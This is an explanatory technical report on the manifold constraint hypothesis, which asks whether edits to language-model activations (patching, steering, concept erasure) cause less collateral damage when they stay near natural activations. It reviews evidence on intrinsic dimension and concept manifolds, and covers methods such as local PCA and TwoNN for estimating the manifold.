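# The manifold constraint hypothesis: should edits to a neural network's activations stay where natural activations lie?

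## What does the manifold constraint hypothesis claim?

The manifold constraint hypothesis is the conjecture that ordinary inputs to a neural network produce internal states close to a curved surface of few dimensions, and that an edit to these states does less unintended damage if it stays on that surface. Researchers make such edits to find out what a network encodes, to alter its behaviour without retraining it, or to remove information such as a person's gender. The edits often damage other information that the researchers wanted to keep. Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar named the hypothesis in July 2026 in their paper *MANCE*, which also presents a method of the same name for removing concepts.

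### Activations and how researchers edit them

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for each token. This list is called an activation, though many papers call it a representation or a hidden state. In the thirteen language models that Avitan and colleagues studied, an activation has between 896 and 5,376 numbers. It can be thought of as a point in a space with one dimension for each number.

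One activation encodes many things at once, such as the topic of the text, its style and facts about the people in it, and these encodings overlap. In biographies, for example, gender correlates with profession, so a model that learns from such text may encode the two in partly the same way. An edit aimed at gender can then also change the encoding of profession.

In most edits, the researcher stops the computation at one layer, replaces the activation with a different one, and lets the remaining layers run. These edits differ in where the replacement comes from.

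In activation patching, the replacement activation comes from another run of the same network. Suppose a researcher runs a model on "The capital of France is" and on "The capital of Italy is", and copies part of an activation from the second run into the first. If the model now answers "Rome", the copied part probably encoded the country. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes patches that range from a whole layer down to a single neuron.

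Steering adds a fixed vector to the activation. If h is the original activation, the new one is h + m·v, where v is the steering vector and the number m sets the strength. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, an introduction from Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, gives truthfulness as an example. To build a steering vector for it, a researcher averages the activations from several true statements and subtracts the average for similar false ones.

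Concept erasure aims to change activations so that nobody can read a chosen concept from them. Researchers check this with probes, small classifiers trained to predict a concept from activations. For example, after erasing gender from the activations of biographies, they train a new probe for gender. The leakage is the difference between its accuracy and that of always guessing the more common gender. They also train a probe for profession before and after the edit to measure how much the edit harmed a concept it should have spared. If the harm is small, the edit is surgical. In many erasure experiments, probes are the only test, and the edited activations never go back into the network.

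### A curve in a plane

A manifold is a smooth, possibly curved surface with few dimensions inside a space with many. A simple example is a circle drawn on a sheet of paper. Locating a point on the sheet takes two numbers, but locating a point on the circle takes only one, the angle. The circle therefore has an intrinsic dimension of one, although the sheet has two dimensions.

Close to any one of its points, the circle looks like a straight line, called the tangent space at that point. (For a manifold with more dimensions, the tangent space is a plane or a higher-dimensional flat subspace.) The direction at right angles to the tangent, which leads off the circle, is called normal. At the point (1, 0), the tangent runs vertically. A step of length 0.1 along it ends at (1, 0.1), only about 0.005 away from the circle. A step of the same length straight outwards ends 0.1 away, twenty times as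 far. The tangent stays close to the circle only for short steps. A step of length 1 along it ends about 0.41 away.

Language models contain something very like this circle. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* describes an experiment in which Meta's Llama 3.1 8B answered questions such as which day comes five days after Sunday. The activations formed seven clusters, one for each day, in a rough circle. A straight line from Monday to Thursday, on the far side, passes through the inside of the circle, where there are no clusters.

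It is much easier to leave a manifold in a space with thousands of dimensions than in a two-dimensional drawing. A manifold of dimension k in a space of dimension d has k independent tangent directions at each point and d − k normal ones (Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues, 2026, *How to track your tangent space*). If k were 20 and d were 2,000, a step in a random direction would on average have 99 per cent of its squared length in normal directions.

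### The formal statement

Avitan and colleagues write M for the manifold of natural activations, those a network produces from ordinary inputs without any edit. An edit turns an activation x into x + δ. It is constrained if x + δ still lies on M, and unconstrained if δ may have any direction and length. The hypothesis is that constrained edits preserve the other concepts in the activation better than unconstrained edits with a matched effect on the target concept.

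The hypothesis makes more sense as a claim about the edits that practical methods find than as a claim about the best possible edit. Removing the constraint can never make the best possible edit worse, because a δ that may point anywhere may also end on M. If a researcher had labels for every concept worth keeping, an optimiser could search directly for an edit that preserves them all, and there would be little need for a manifold. But Avitan and colleagues point out that the other concepts are usually unknown. The hope is that staying where natural activations lie will protect concepts that nobody has labelled.

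Staying on the manifold is not enough, however, to stop an edit from changing more than intended. If a researcher replaces the activation for a female nurse's biography with the one for a male surgeon's, the result is natural, but the profession has changed along with the gender. MANCE also keeps each step short compared with the distance to neighbouring natural activations, and this second restriction may help prevent such side effects.

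Researchers used the idea before it had this name. Grant and colleagues had already proposed a way to keep patched activations close to natural ones, and they cited earlier work that constrained counterfactual examples to the manifold of a dataset. Five months before *MANCE* appeared, *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used an "activation manifold hypothesis" to explain why strong steering makes text incoherent.

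### Why the effects must match

An edit that changes nothing preserves everything. Without the condition of a matched effect, the weakest edit would always win.

Xu and colleagues steered two models, Gemma-2-9B-IT and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, at many strengths and measured both the pull towards the target concept and the ability to produce coherent text that fits the task. The pull at first grew roughly in proportion to the strength, then levelled off. Coherence was highest near zero strength and fell as the steering got stronger in either direction. A weak constrained edit is therefore likely to damage coherence less than a strong unconstrained one, whether or not the manifold constraint hypothesis is true.

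Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) made a properly matched comparison in *The Shape of Beliefs*. They gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of random whole numbers from a normal distribution, and the model's predictions for the next number came to follow the same distribution. They then took activations from lists with a mean of 300 and a standard deviation of 100, and steered them with the aim of moving the predicted mean to 500 while keeping the same spread. Moving the activations in a straight line towards those for a mean of 700 brought the predicted mean to 500 but made the variance large. Moving them along the curve that runs through the activations for the means in between also brought the predicted mean to 500, with a spread much closer to the original. Since both edits had the same effect on the mean, the difference in spread is a difference in side effects.

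In most tasks it is hard to set the effect so exactly, so Avitan and colleagues fixed the damage and compared the effects. They allowed each method to lower accuracy on the control concepts by at most 1, 3, 5 or 10 percentage points, and recorded the lowest leakage it reached within each limit. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) does the same for steering, limiting how much capability the model may lose. It also compares each steering vector with control vectors of the same length. Matching length alone would not make the comparison fair, because edits of the same length can differ widely in their effects.

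A damage limit covers only what the researcher thinks to measure. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, steering that stayed within the limit could still degrade capabilities outside the protected set. Erasure has the same gap, since a method might preserve information about profession but damage a concept that nobody trained a probe for. This is a problem for the hypothesis because its main appeal is that it would protect unlabelled concepts.

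### Three claims that can come apart

Arguments for constrained edits usually rest on three claims, and each can be true or false without the others.

One is that natural activations concentrate near a manifold. Xu and colleagues express this as a probability:

Pr[distance(h, M) ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − p

They assume that if the model handles an input stably, the activation h lies within a small distance ε of M, except with a small probability p.

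Xu and colleagues separately assume that leaving the manifold does harm: the further an activation lies from M, the less reliably the rest of the network can decode it. This could be false even if natural activations do concentrate near M. Grant and colleagues note that moving an activation off the manifold in some directions has no effect on the next step of the computation, because the weight matrix there maps those directions to zero. In other cases the effect may fade. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, inserted artificial activations into language models and found signs that later layers gradually moved them towards regions typical of natural ones. Edits could also do harm without a manifold. If natural activations filled a solid ball with as many dimensions as the space itself, there would be no low-dimensional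 surface to stay on, but a long enough steering vector would still push them out of the ball and perhaps garble the output.

The remaining, practical claim is that holding edits to an estimate of M reduces the harm, since researchers never have M itself, only an estimate from a finite sample. Avitan and colleagues warn that their estimate gets worse where natural activations are sparse or the manifold curves strongly. They also expect the advantage over unconstrained edits to shrink as the manifold's intrinsic dimension approaches the dimension of the full space.

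Constrained edits may be useful even if no true manifold exists. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) explicitly does not claim that one does. Its data for each task come from a few hundred facts, with about 21 paraphrases of each, so they are finite and clustered. The paper relies on the weaker idea that a network can learn a useful low-dimensional approximation and that edits following this approximation change behaviour more smoothly.

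The success of a constrained method is therefore direct evidence only for the practical claim. The constraint might help only because it limits edits to directions in which the data vary a lot. A failure is just as hard to interpret, since it may come from a poor estimate of the manifold rather than a flaw in the hypothesis.

### The whole layer and the single concept

Researchers use the word "manifold" for two objects. The activation manifold of a layer is the region near which all its natural activations lie, whatever the text is about. Mackey and colleagues define it as the part of the space where activations occur in practice. A concept manifold, such as the weekday circle, is much smaller. It is the curve or surface that activations trace as one concept varies.

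*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) uses "activation manifold" for what this report calls a concept manifold. Its manifold is a curve fitted through averages, one for each value of a concept such as the day of the week. MANCE takes the natural activations nearest to the one it is editing and estimates the directions in which they vary, whichever concepts cause the variation. This is a local estimate of the activation manifold in this report's sense, although it uses only one dataset at a time.

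Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, offer a model that connects concept manifolds to the activation manifold. They treat each activation as a sum of points, each from a different concept manifold, with only a few of the many concepts active at once. The activation for a sentence about a cold Monday might then be the sum of a point on the weekday circle, a point on a temperature curve, and a few others. The activation manifold would consist of all the sums that natural text produces. Bhalla and colleagues do not claim that real networks fit this model exactly, and they describe the word "manifold" as partly convention and "partly hope".

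An edit can stay on one kind of manifold while leaving the other. The centre of the weekday circle is off the concept manifold, but it could still lie on the activation manifold if an ordinary sentence that doesn't specify the day produces an activation there. Conversely, a move along the weekday circle could leave the activation manifold if it creates a combination of concepts that never occurs in natural text. A curve fitted through averages may also leave the activation manifold, because the average of several points on a curved surface need not lie on that surface. Experiments with the weekday circle therefore test which path an edit to a single concept should take. The hypothesis Avitan and colleagues named is broader, since it concerns the region where all of a layer's natural activations lie and every other concept those activations encode.

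## Do natural activations lie near a low-dimensional manifold?

Natural activations concentrate in a small part of activation space, but that part is probably not a smooth manifold. In language models, most estimates put the intrinsic dimension of a whole layer's activations below 40, though each activation has hundreds or thousands of coordinates, and the activations for some individual concepts lie along clear curves. However, activations also form clusters, their local dimension seems to vary, and the usual argument for a smooth surface applies better to images than to text.

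### From data to activations

The argument starts with the manifold hypothesis, a long-standing idea in machine learning that images, text and similar data have many coordinates but lie on or near a manifold of few dimensions, because only a few things in them vary independently. Goodfire gives the example of a simulated car rolling through a valley. An image of the scene has many pixels, but if only the car's position changes, one number determines every pixel, and the possible images form a curve. Goodfire trained a network to predict the next image and found that its activations for different positions of the car also formed a curve, with neighbouring positions next to each other.

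Activations can inherit few dimensions from the data because a network's layers do not add any. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, prove this for any layer f that is Lipschitz, which means that some fixed number L satisfies

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖

for every pair of inputs x and y. Such a layer can bend, stretch or flatten a curve, but it cannot turn a curve into a surface. Most standard components of neural networks meet the condition, and so does any stack of them. The intrinsic dimension can therefore only stay the same or fall from one layer to the next. If a set of images varies in 20 independent ways, no layer's activations for them can have more than 20 dimensions.

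### Why text is a harder case

Unlike an image, a token can't change gradually into another, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday". A language model starts by turning each token into a fixed vector, called its embedding, and the vocabulary is finite. Schulte and Rügamer point out that a finite set of points has an intrinsic dimension of zero. Later layers cannot raise the dimension, so the activations for all texts up to a given length also have a dimension of zero.

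This result is correct but not very informative. A row of printed dots is also zero-dimensional up close, but it looks like a line from arm's length. Mistral 7B, an open model with a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, can receive more than 10²² different sequences of five tokens, which is enough points to trace out a surface. Whether they do is a question for experiments, and the answer may depend on the scale at which one looks. The inputs don't guarantee smoothness, so the network must have learned any smoothness that exists.

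### Circles, helices and ripples

The clearest evidence that networks learn smooth shapes comes from single concepts. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched for such shapes with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few learned directions. They grouped directions that point in similar ways, kept only one group's contribution to each activation, and plotted the result along the axes of greatest variation. In layer 7 of GPT-2 small, the plot for one group showed the days of the week in order around a circle. Plots for two other groups showed the same pattern for the months and for the years of the twentieth century. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months.

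These circles affect what models do. Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". In early layers, replacing only the circular part of the activation for the starting day shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. But their search, which produced 1,000 groups of directions in GPT-2, found few interpretable shapes. They say they do not know whether such shapes are rare or whether their method missed some.

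Activations for numbers have a more complicated shape. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) modelled the activation for a number a in three open models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, as a weighted combination of nine functions: a itself, and the sine and cosine of 2πa/T for the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. With a single period, this would be an ordinary helix, a circle drawn out along a line. The numbers 17 and 27 have the same position on the circle with period 10 because they share a last digit, but they differ along the line.

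To test the fit, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave GPT-J an addition problem with one number changed, then patched in the activation for the original number. At the best layer, this raised the score of the original answer by 8.34. Patching in a point on the fitted helix instead raised it by 7.21, and an approximation built from the nine directions of greatest variation raised it by 6.13. The helix therefore captures most of what the model uses for addition. It did worse than the nine-direction approximation on three of five other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5, so the activations probably have structure that the helix misses. The fit covers only the numbers from 0 to 99. At 100, GPT-J's activations jump along their main direction of variation, which suggests that the model represents three-digit numbers separately.

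To predict where fixed-width text breaks, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku has to track how many characters the current line already contains. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) averaged the model's layer 2 activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages lay in order along a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95 per cent of the variation among them. Moving the activation from one count's average to another's within only those six dimensions was enough to change whether the model started a new line.

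The curve twists because the model has to keep many counts distinct in few dimensions. Along a straight line, 150 counts would fit only if some vectors grew very long or neighbouring counts lay too close together to distinguish. Giving every count its own direction would take 150 dimensions. A curve that ripples through six dimensions keeps the counts apart with vectors of similar length. Gurnee and colleagues got the same ripples in a simulation without language, where points on a six-dimensional sphere attracted their near neighbours and repelled all the others.

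### Where the shapes come from

The training data may explain why the points fall in the right order. Nearby months tend to appear in similar contexts, so learning to predict text should lead a network to represent them similarly. Wurgaft and colleagues credit this explanation to two 2026 papers, *Symmetries in language statistics shape the geometry of model representations* by Karkada and colleagues and *From data statistics to feature geometry* by Prieto and colleagues. Both connect the geometry of concepts such as weekdays to statistical patterns in the training text. GPT-2's circle fits this explanation well. The model answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions from Engels and colleagues correctly, so the circle is unlikely to have developed for calendar arithmetic.

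Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, work out what follows if similar values of a concept get similar vectors. They assume that each value has its own unit vector, which changes continuously with the value. They also assume that for nearby values the cosine of the angle between the vectors is g(d²), where d is the distance between the values and g is a decreasing function. The squared distance between two such vectors is 2 − 2g(d²), which is approximately −2g′(0)d² when d is small, since g(0) = 1. A small step in the concept therefore moves the vector by about √(−2g′(0)) times the size of the step, whatever the starting value. Adding up small steps shows that lengths along the curve traced by the vectors are proportional to distances in the concept, however much the curve twists.

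GPT-2's representations of the years of the twentieth century are consistent with this picture. Modell and colleagues ranked the years by their position along the curve, and this ranking correlated with chronological order at over 0.99.

The same theory implies that a concept with only a few separate values produces separate points, not a curve. This matters for the weekday circle, the most famous example. Engels and colleagues saw nothing between neighbouring days in their plots, and then tried phrases such as "very early on Monday". In layer 30 of Mistral 7B, the activations shifted slightly towards the previous day, which they took as a sign that the circle represents time continuously.

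Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, looked harder for inputs that would fill the gaps. In Llama 3.1 8B, adding a clock time moved the activation for a day by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days were at least 44 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far. Nearly all the variation due to clock time lay outside the plane of the circle. Gupta and colleagues also tried sentences that were uncertain between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." These activations stayed in line with one of the two days, rather than falling between them, but moved towards the centre of the circle. They were 21 to 27 per cent closer to it when the two days were equally likely.

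Text can thus produce activations inside the circle, but Gupta and colleagues found little sign that it produces them along the arcs between days. They describe the weekdays as seven spokes and warn that a concept with seven values may be especially likely to look this way. Colours, which vary continuously, could look different.

### How many dimensions does a whole layer have?

Researchers estimate the intrinsic dimension of a layer from the distances between each activation and its nearest neighbours. The estimates are far lower than the number of coordinates. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) covers six models with between 768 and 2,048 coordinates. In each model, the highest estimate for any layer was about 19 to 22, or 1 to 3 per cent of the number of coordinates. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) reports estimates from 5 to 38 in models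 with 768 to 4,096 coordinates. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) used the last-token activations from 50,000 Wikipedia passages. All its models had more than 3,500 coordinates, and the estimates were orders of magnitude lower, with a peak in the middle layers.

Activations with a low intrinsic dimension can still spread across many more linear directions. Anderson (2026), in *The Geometry of Thought*, measured activations in Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters while they reasoned step by step. The local dimension was about 20 to 25, but capturing 95 per cent of the variation took between 235 and 501 linear directions. Either a strongly curved surface or many flat pieces pointing in different directions would produce this gap. The figures need some caution because the paper also describes the two measures as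 roughly equal for legal reasoning in the larger model, which does not fit a local dimension of 25.

Schulte and Rügamer raise a more serious problem with all such estimates. The common methods give values that are too low when the true dimension is high, and the shortfall grows steeply. In Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia-6.9B, the estimates also rise through the early layers, although the theorem above rules out any increase in the true dimension. They rise because activations move apart as they pass through these layers, and the distances to near and far neighbours grow by similar amounts. Schulte and Rügamer conclude that the estimates are "not at all indicative" of the true intrinsic dimension, and think they instead reflect how evenly the variation spreads over different straight directions.

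This criticism may be too strong for edits, because the theorem concerns dimension at ever smaller distances, whereas an edit moves an activation by a definite amount. A ribbon one metre long and one millimetre wide is two-dimensional, but at a scale of one centimetre it looks like a curve. If a layer stretched the ribbon's width a hundredfold, it would look two-dimensional at that scale, although its true dimension had not changed. A rising estimate of dimension could reflect a real change of this kind. Still, an estimate of 20 does not mean that there are 20 directions in which an edit can safely go.

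The samples also cover a narrow range of text. Even 50,000 Wikipedia passages leave out most of the text a model processes, including computer code and conversation. The full set of natural activations may well have more dimensions than any one of these samples, or consist of several parts with different numbers of dimensions.

### Evidence against a smooth manifold

In *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) tested whether token embeddings lie on a smooth manifold. On a manifold of dimension k, the number of points within a small distance r of any given point should grow in proportion to rᵏ. On a surface, where k = 2, doubling r should take in about four times as many points. A plot of this number against r on logarithmic axes is then a straight line with slope k. Robinson and colleagues looked for tokens where the slope changed abruptly, which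 could indicate a sharp tip, a pinch or a junction between parts of different dimension.

They found such tokens in all four models: 68 in GPT-2, 54 in Pythia-6.9B, 40 in Mistral 7B and 33 in Llemma 7B, a model for mathematics. This is only about one token in a thousand, but the test requires strong evidence to flag a token, and the area around an unflagged token may still not be smooth. I think the variation in local dimension is the stronger evidence.

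A single connected manifold has the same dimension everywhere, but in Mistral 7B, a quarter of the tokens had an estimated dimension of 9 or less, and another quarter had 220 or more.

This is limited evidence about edits, for two reasons. A smooth manifold that curves very sharply would also fail the test, and Robinson and colleagues had to estimate how much curvature to allow by inspecting graphs. More importantly, they tested embeddings, before the first layer has added any context, while most edits target later layers. They also prove that longer contexts cannot permanently remove the irregularities, but the proof applies to whole sequences of embeddings rather than to the single activation that a researcher edits.

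Llemma 7B also illustrates how noise could hide a manifold. The median dimension of its embeddings was 4,096, the full number of coordinates, at short distances, but only 11 at longer distances. Noise would produce this pattern. Suppose that activations lie on a smooth surface, except for random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 in each of 4,096 coordinates. A typical activation is then about 0.01 × √4,096 = 0.64 away from the surface. At distances well below 0.64 the activations spread in every direction, and the surface becomes visible only at longer distances. Natural activations would then lie near a manifold but almost never on it, so an edit that landed exactly on the surface would be slightly unusual.

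Activations may also lie on several manifolds with gaps between them. For images, Schulte and Rügamer cite Brown and colleagues (2023), who found that different classes of image seem to occupy disconnected regions with different intrinsic dimensions. The seven weekday clusters and the break at 100 in GPT-J's numbers may be signs of similar gaps in language models. Anderson also found that activations during reasoning about code fell into clusters, which were more distinct in the larger model. If there are gaps, an edit that moves an activation gradually from one region to another has to cross one.

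### From single concepts to a whole layer

The experiments that found circles and helices do not show that these shapes are parts of one smooth manifold containing all of a layer's activations, partly because many of the experiments work with averages. Gurnee and colleagues' 95 per cent refers to variation among 150 averages, and averaging removes everything else that differs between texts. Individual activations follow the pattern much less closely. When Gurnee and colleagues trained probes to read the character count from individual activations, the typical error was five characters.

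Gupta and colleagues measured the scatter around the weekday circle, which averaging can hide. They used two thirds of a set of about 50,000 web page excerpts, each ending in a weekday. Activations for the same day lay about 0.65 circle radii from their average, not much less than the 0.90 radii between neighbouring days. Most of this scatter came from the preceding text, which shifted all seven days together. Subtracting this shared shift reduced the scatter to 0.23 radii. The weekday pattern is therefore real, but its position depends on the rest of the text.

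This is what one would expect if an activation is a sum of points from different concept manifolds, as in Bhalla and colleagues' model. Engels and colleagues propose a similar sum, and Modell and colleagues write it as

ρ₁v₁ + ρ₂v₂ + ρ₃v₃ + …

where each v is one of these points and each ρ measures how strongly its concept is present, with ρ = 0 for an absent concept.

Even if every concept manifold were smooth, such sums would not generally form one smooth manifold. The dimension changes from text to text, because a text that mentions a colour and a year can vary in more ways than one that mentions neither. There are also sharp points. As ρ falls to zero, a circle shrinks to a point, so the circles of all sizes together form a cone, and no flat surface approximates a cone at its tip. Engels and colleagues saw something like this in their data, where the main direction of variation was the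 strength of the concept, and they suggested that a cone describes the overall shape better than a circle.

The sum also makes the low estimates for whole layers harder to explain. If 100 concepts were present in a text and each could vary independently, the local dimension would be at least 100, not 20. Perhaps few concepts vary independently at any one time, or most vary too little to affect the distances between neighbours. The estimates could also be too low.

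A method such as MANCE requires the natural activations near the one it edits to vary mainly in a few shared directions, but the whole layer does not have to form one smooth manifold. This condition can hold on each part of a union of manifolds. It is likely to fail near a junction or between clusters, where the nearest neighbours belong to different parts and vary in different directions.

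## How is the manifold estimated from data?

A researcher who wants to edit one activation only needs to know which directions the manifold runs in near that activation, and can estimate them roughly from the nearest natural activations. Other methods fit a curve, a graph or a generative model to a larger sample. All of these methods have to fill in the gaps between sampled activations, and each makes a different assumption to do so. Most also process one activation at a time, so they can't detect whether it fits the text that came before it.

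### Fitting a flat patch to the neighbours

Principal component analysis finds the direction in which a set of points varies most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most, and so on. Local principal component analysis does this for only the nearest neighbours of one activation, which gives an estimate of the tangent space there. Avitan and colleagues use it in MANCE, in four steps:

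1. Find the k natural activations closest to the activation x.
2. Subtract their average from each of them.
3. Compute the principal directions of the result, and how far the neighbours spread along each one.
4. Keep the q directions with the largest spread. Together they span the estimated tangent space.

MANCE then projects each edit onto this space, keeping only the part that lies along the q directions. If u is the direction that would erase the concept fastest, and the columns of the matrix B are the q directions, the projection is BBᵀu.

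Suppose the manifold is a circle of radius 1, and the five natural activations nearest to the point (1, 0) lie at angles of −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.2 radians. More than 99 per cent of their variation is vertical, so the method finds the tangent easily. In a much sparser sample, the five nearest might lie at −90, −45, 0, 45 and 90 degrees, and only 78 per cent of their variation would be vertical. The rest comes from the curve of the circle, but it looks the same as variation along a second dimension of the manifold.

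The result then depends on the choice of q. In one of their measures, Grant and colleagues keep as many directions as are needed to explain 95 per cent of the local variation. On the circle, this rule would keep one direction in the dense sample and two in the sparse one. Two directions span the whole plane, so the constraint would rule nothing out for the sparse sample.

### How many directions to keep

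MANCE chooses q with TwoNN ("two nearest neighbours"), an estimator that Facco, d'Errico and colleagues introduced in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (2017). TwoNN uses only the distances r₁ and r₂ from each activation to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours.

The idea is that these two distances tend to be more alike in higher dimensions. Suppose natural activations are spread evenly around a given activation, at least as far as its second neighbour. The first neighbour is then equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius r₂. The volume of a ball in d dimensions grows with the d-th power of its radius, so the chance that the first neighbour is closer than r₂/μ is μ⁻ᵈ. In other words,

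Pr[r₂/r₁ > μ] = μ⁻ᵈ

The density of the sample has dropped out, and only the dimension remains. It follows that the logarithm of the ratio is 1/d on average, which gives the estimate

d = N / Σ ln(r₂/r₁)

where N is the number of activations and the sum runs over all of them.

Suppose five activations have the ratios 1.1, 1.2, 1.5, 1.9 and 3.0. The logarithms are 0.095, 0.182, 0.405, 0.642 and 1.099, which add up to 2.42, so the estimated dimension is 5/2.42, or about 2.1. *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2021) uses N − 1 instead of N to remove a bias. This correction would lower the estimate here to 1.7, but it hardly matters with thousands of activations. Facco and colleagues' original version fits a straight line to the distribution of the ratios instead of averaging their logarithms.

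TwoNN works well on curved manifolds because a point's second neighbour is usually so close that the manifold is nearly flat over that distance. *Curvature-Aware Radius Shrinkage for Adaptive Nearest Neighbor Classification* (2026) adopts it for this reason. Facco and colleagues tested it on 2,500 points from a Swiss roll, a flat sheet rolled up in three dimensions, and estimated the dimension as 2.01. It did much worse on a 20-dimensional dataset with many outlying points, where the first estimate was 6.05 because a few isolated points had very large ratios. Discarding the 10% of points with the largest ratios raised the estimate to 22.16.

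Using only very close neighbours also makes TwoNN sensitive to noise. Denti and colleagues placed 5,000 points along a spiral in three dimensions and added a little noise to each coordinate. The spiral is a curve, so its dimension is 1, but TwoNN gave 2.99. Each point's two nearest neighbours were so close that their distances from it mostly reflected the noise.

More data can make this problem worse, because it brings neighbours closer together. Facco and colleagues showed this with a plane that had slight noise in 20 other directions. With about 1,000 points the estimate was 2, but it rose as they added more. They suggest repeating the estimate on smaller and smaller subsamples and looking for a range of sizes where it stays constant. Denti and colleagues get a similar effect by using more distant neighbours. The estimate at these larger distances is probably more useful for edits, because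 it counts the directions in which activations vary by a meaningful amount.

High dimensions are harder to estimate accurately. Half of the neighbour-distance ratios should fall below 2^(1/d), which is 1.41 in two dimensions, 1.035 in 20 and 1.0017 in 400. When the ratios are that close to 1, even slight unevenness in the density can distort the estimate. The sample needed to cover a manifold evenly also grows exponentially with its dimension, so Denti and colleagues treat high estimates as lower bounds. *A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) proposes another estimator that uses ratios of neighbour distances and needs calibration for each sample size.

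This matters for MANCE. Avitan and colleagues estimated a dimension of 34 to 53 on prompts that test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and 365 to 461 on biographies. The biography estimates are far higher than most published estimates for language models. The difference may be partly because a language model wrote the sycophancy prompts, so they may be less varied than real biographies.

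A rank of 400 also makes it hard to call the estimate local. After step 2 above, k neighbours can span at most k − 1 directions, so MANCE would need at least 401 neighbours for each activation. Each of its text experiments had 7,200 training activations, so a neighbourhood would contain more than 5% of them.

### Why tangent steps drift

Even an edit along the exact tangent can leave the manifold. On the earlier circle of radius 1, a single step of length 1 along the tangent from (1, 0) ends at (1, 1), which is √2, or about 1.414, from the centre.

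If we now take ten steps of 0.1 and recompute the tangent before each one, every step is at right angles to the line from the centre to the point. By Pythagoras' theorem, each step adds 0.1² = 0.01 to the squared distance from the centre. After ten steps, the squared distance rises from 1 to 1.1, so the distance is about 1.049. A hundred steps of 0.01 would end at a distance of about 1.005.

Smaller steps each cause less drift, but nothing returns the point to the circle, so the drift adds up. After a hundred steps of 0.1 around the circle, the point is 1.414 from the centre, the same distance as after the single large step.

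The point drifts because tangent projection adjusts only the step. It removes the part of each step that leads away from the manifold, but does not correct drift from earlier steps. A true projection moves the point to the nearest place on the manifold. On the circle, this means dividing the point's coordinates by its distance from the centre. With a true projection after each of the ten steps, the point would move 0.997 radians round the circle and end at a distance of exactly 1 from the centre.

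True projection is harder because it requires knowing where the manifold is, and not only which way it runs. Grant and colleagues give a formula for an approximate version:

Π(x) = μ + QQᵀ(x − μ)

Here μ is the average of the nearest natural activations, and the columns of Q are their main directions of variation. The formula moves x onto the flat patch through μ.

This pulls the point back but can overshoot, because a flat patch through the average of points on a curve lies inside the curve. For the five closely spaced neighbours above, the average is (0.990, 0). The formula would move a point at (1.049, 0) to (0.990, 0), from 0.049 outside the circle to 0.010 inside. For the five widely spaced neighbours, it would move the point to (0.483, 0), more than ten times as far from the circle as before.

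MANCE uses tangent projection. It limits each step to a tenth of the average distance to the nearest natural activations and recomputes the tangent space at each step, which should keep drift off the manifold small. But it measures that distance from the activation's current position, so if the activation drifts away, the limit allows larger steps. How far it drifts depends on how strongly the manifold curves.

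### Curves, graphs and learned densities

A researcher who has labels for a concept can avoid drift by fitting a curve and choosing points on it directly. Wurgaft and colleagues draw a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces, through the average activation for each of the concept's values. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* points out that the researcher has to supply the labels and the order of the values, and specify whether the curve closes into a loop.

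A spline also joins neighbouring averages whether or not any natural activations lie between them. If Gupta and colleagues are right that the weekdays form separate spokes, the arcs between the days come mainly from the choice to fit a spline.

Researchers can estimate distances along the manifold without labels by building a graph. They link each activation to its nearest neighbours and measure the distance between two activations along the shortest route through these links. On the circle, opposite points are 2 apart in a straight line. If 100 evenly spaced points are each linked to the next, the shortest route between opposite points is 3.14, almost the same as the distance along the arc.

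One wrong link across a narrow gap can create a shortcut that makes many of these distances too short. Diffusion distances are less sensitive to such links. They are based on random walks that start at an activation and follow links for a fixed number of steps. Two activations are close if walks from each have similar probabilities of ending at the same points. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* uses a version called PHATE, which compares the logarithms of these probabilities.

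A graph gives distances only between activations already in the sample, but an edit usually needs a new activation. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* therefore trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses activations and reconstructs them, so that straight-line distances between the compressed versions match a chosen distance such as PHATE's. Gaps remain a problem because if the activations form separate clusters with no links between them, the graph has no route from one cluster to another.

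The most flexible approach is to learn how common activations are in each part of the space. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, trained diffusion models on a billion activations from web text. A diffusion model learns where natural activations are common by learning to remove random noise from them. It does not assume that they lie on a smooth surface, have the same dimension everywhere or form a single piece.

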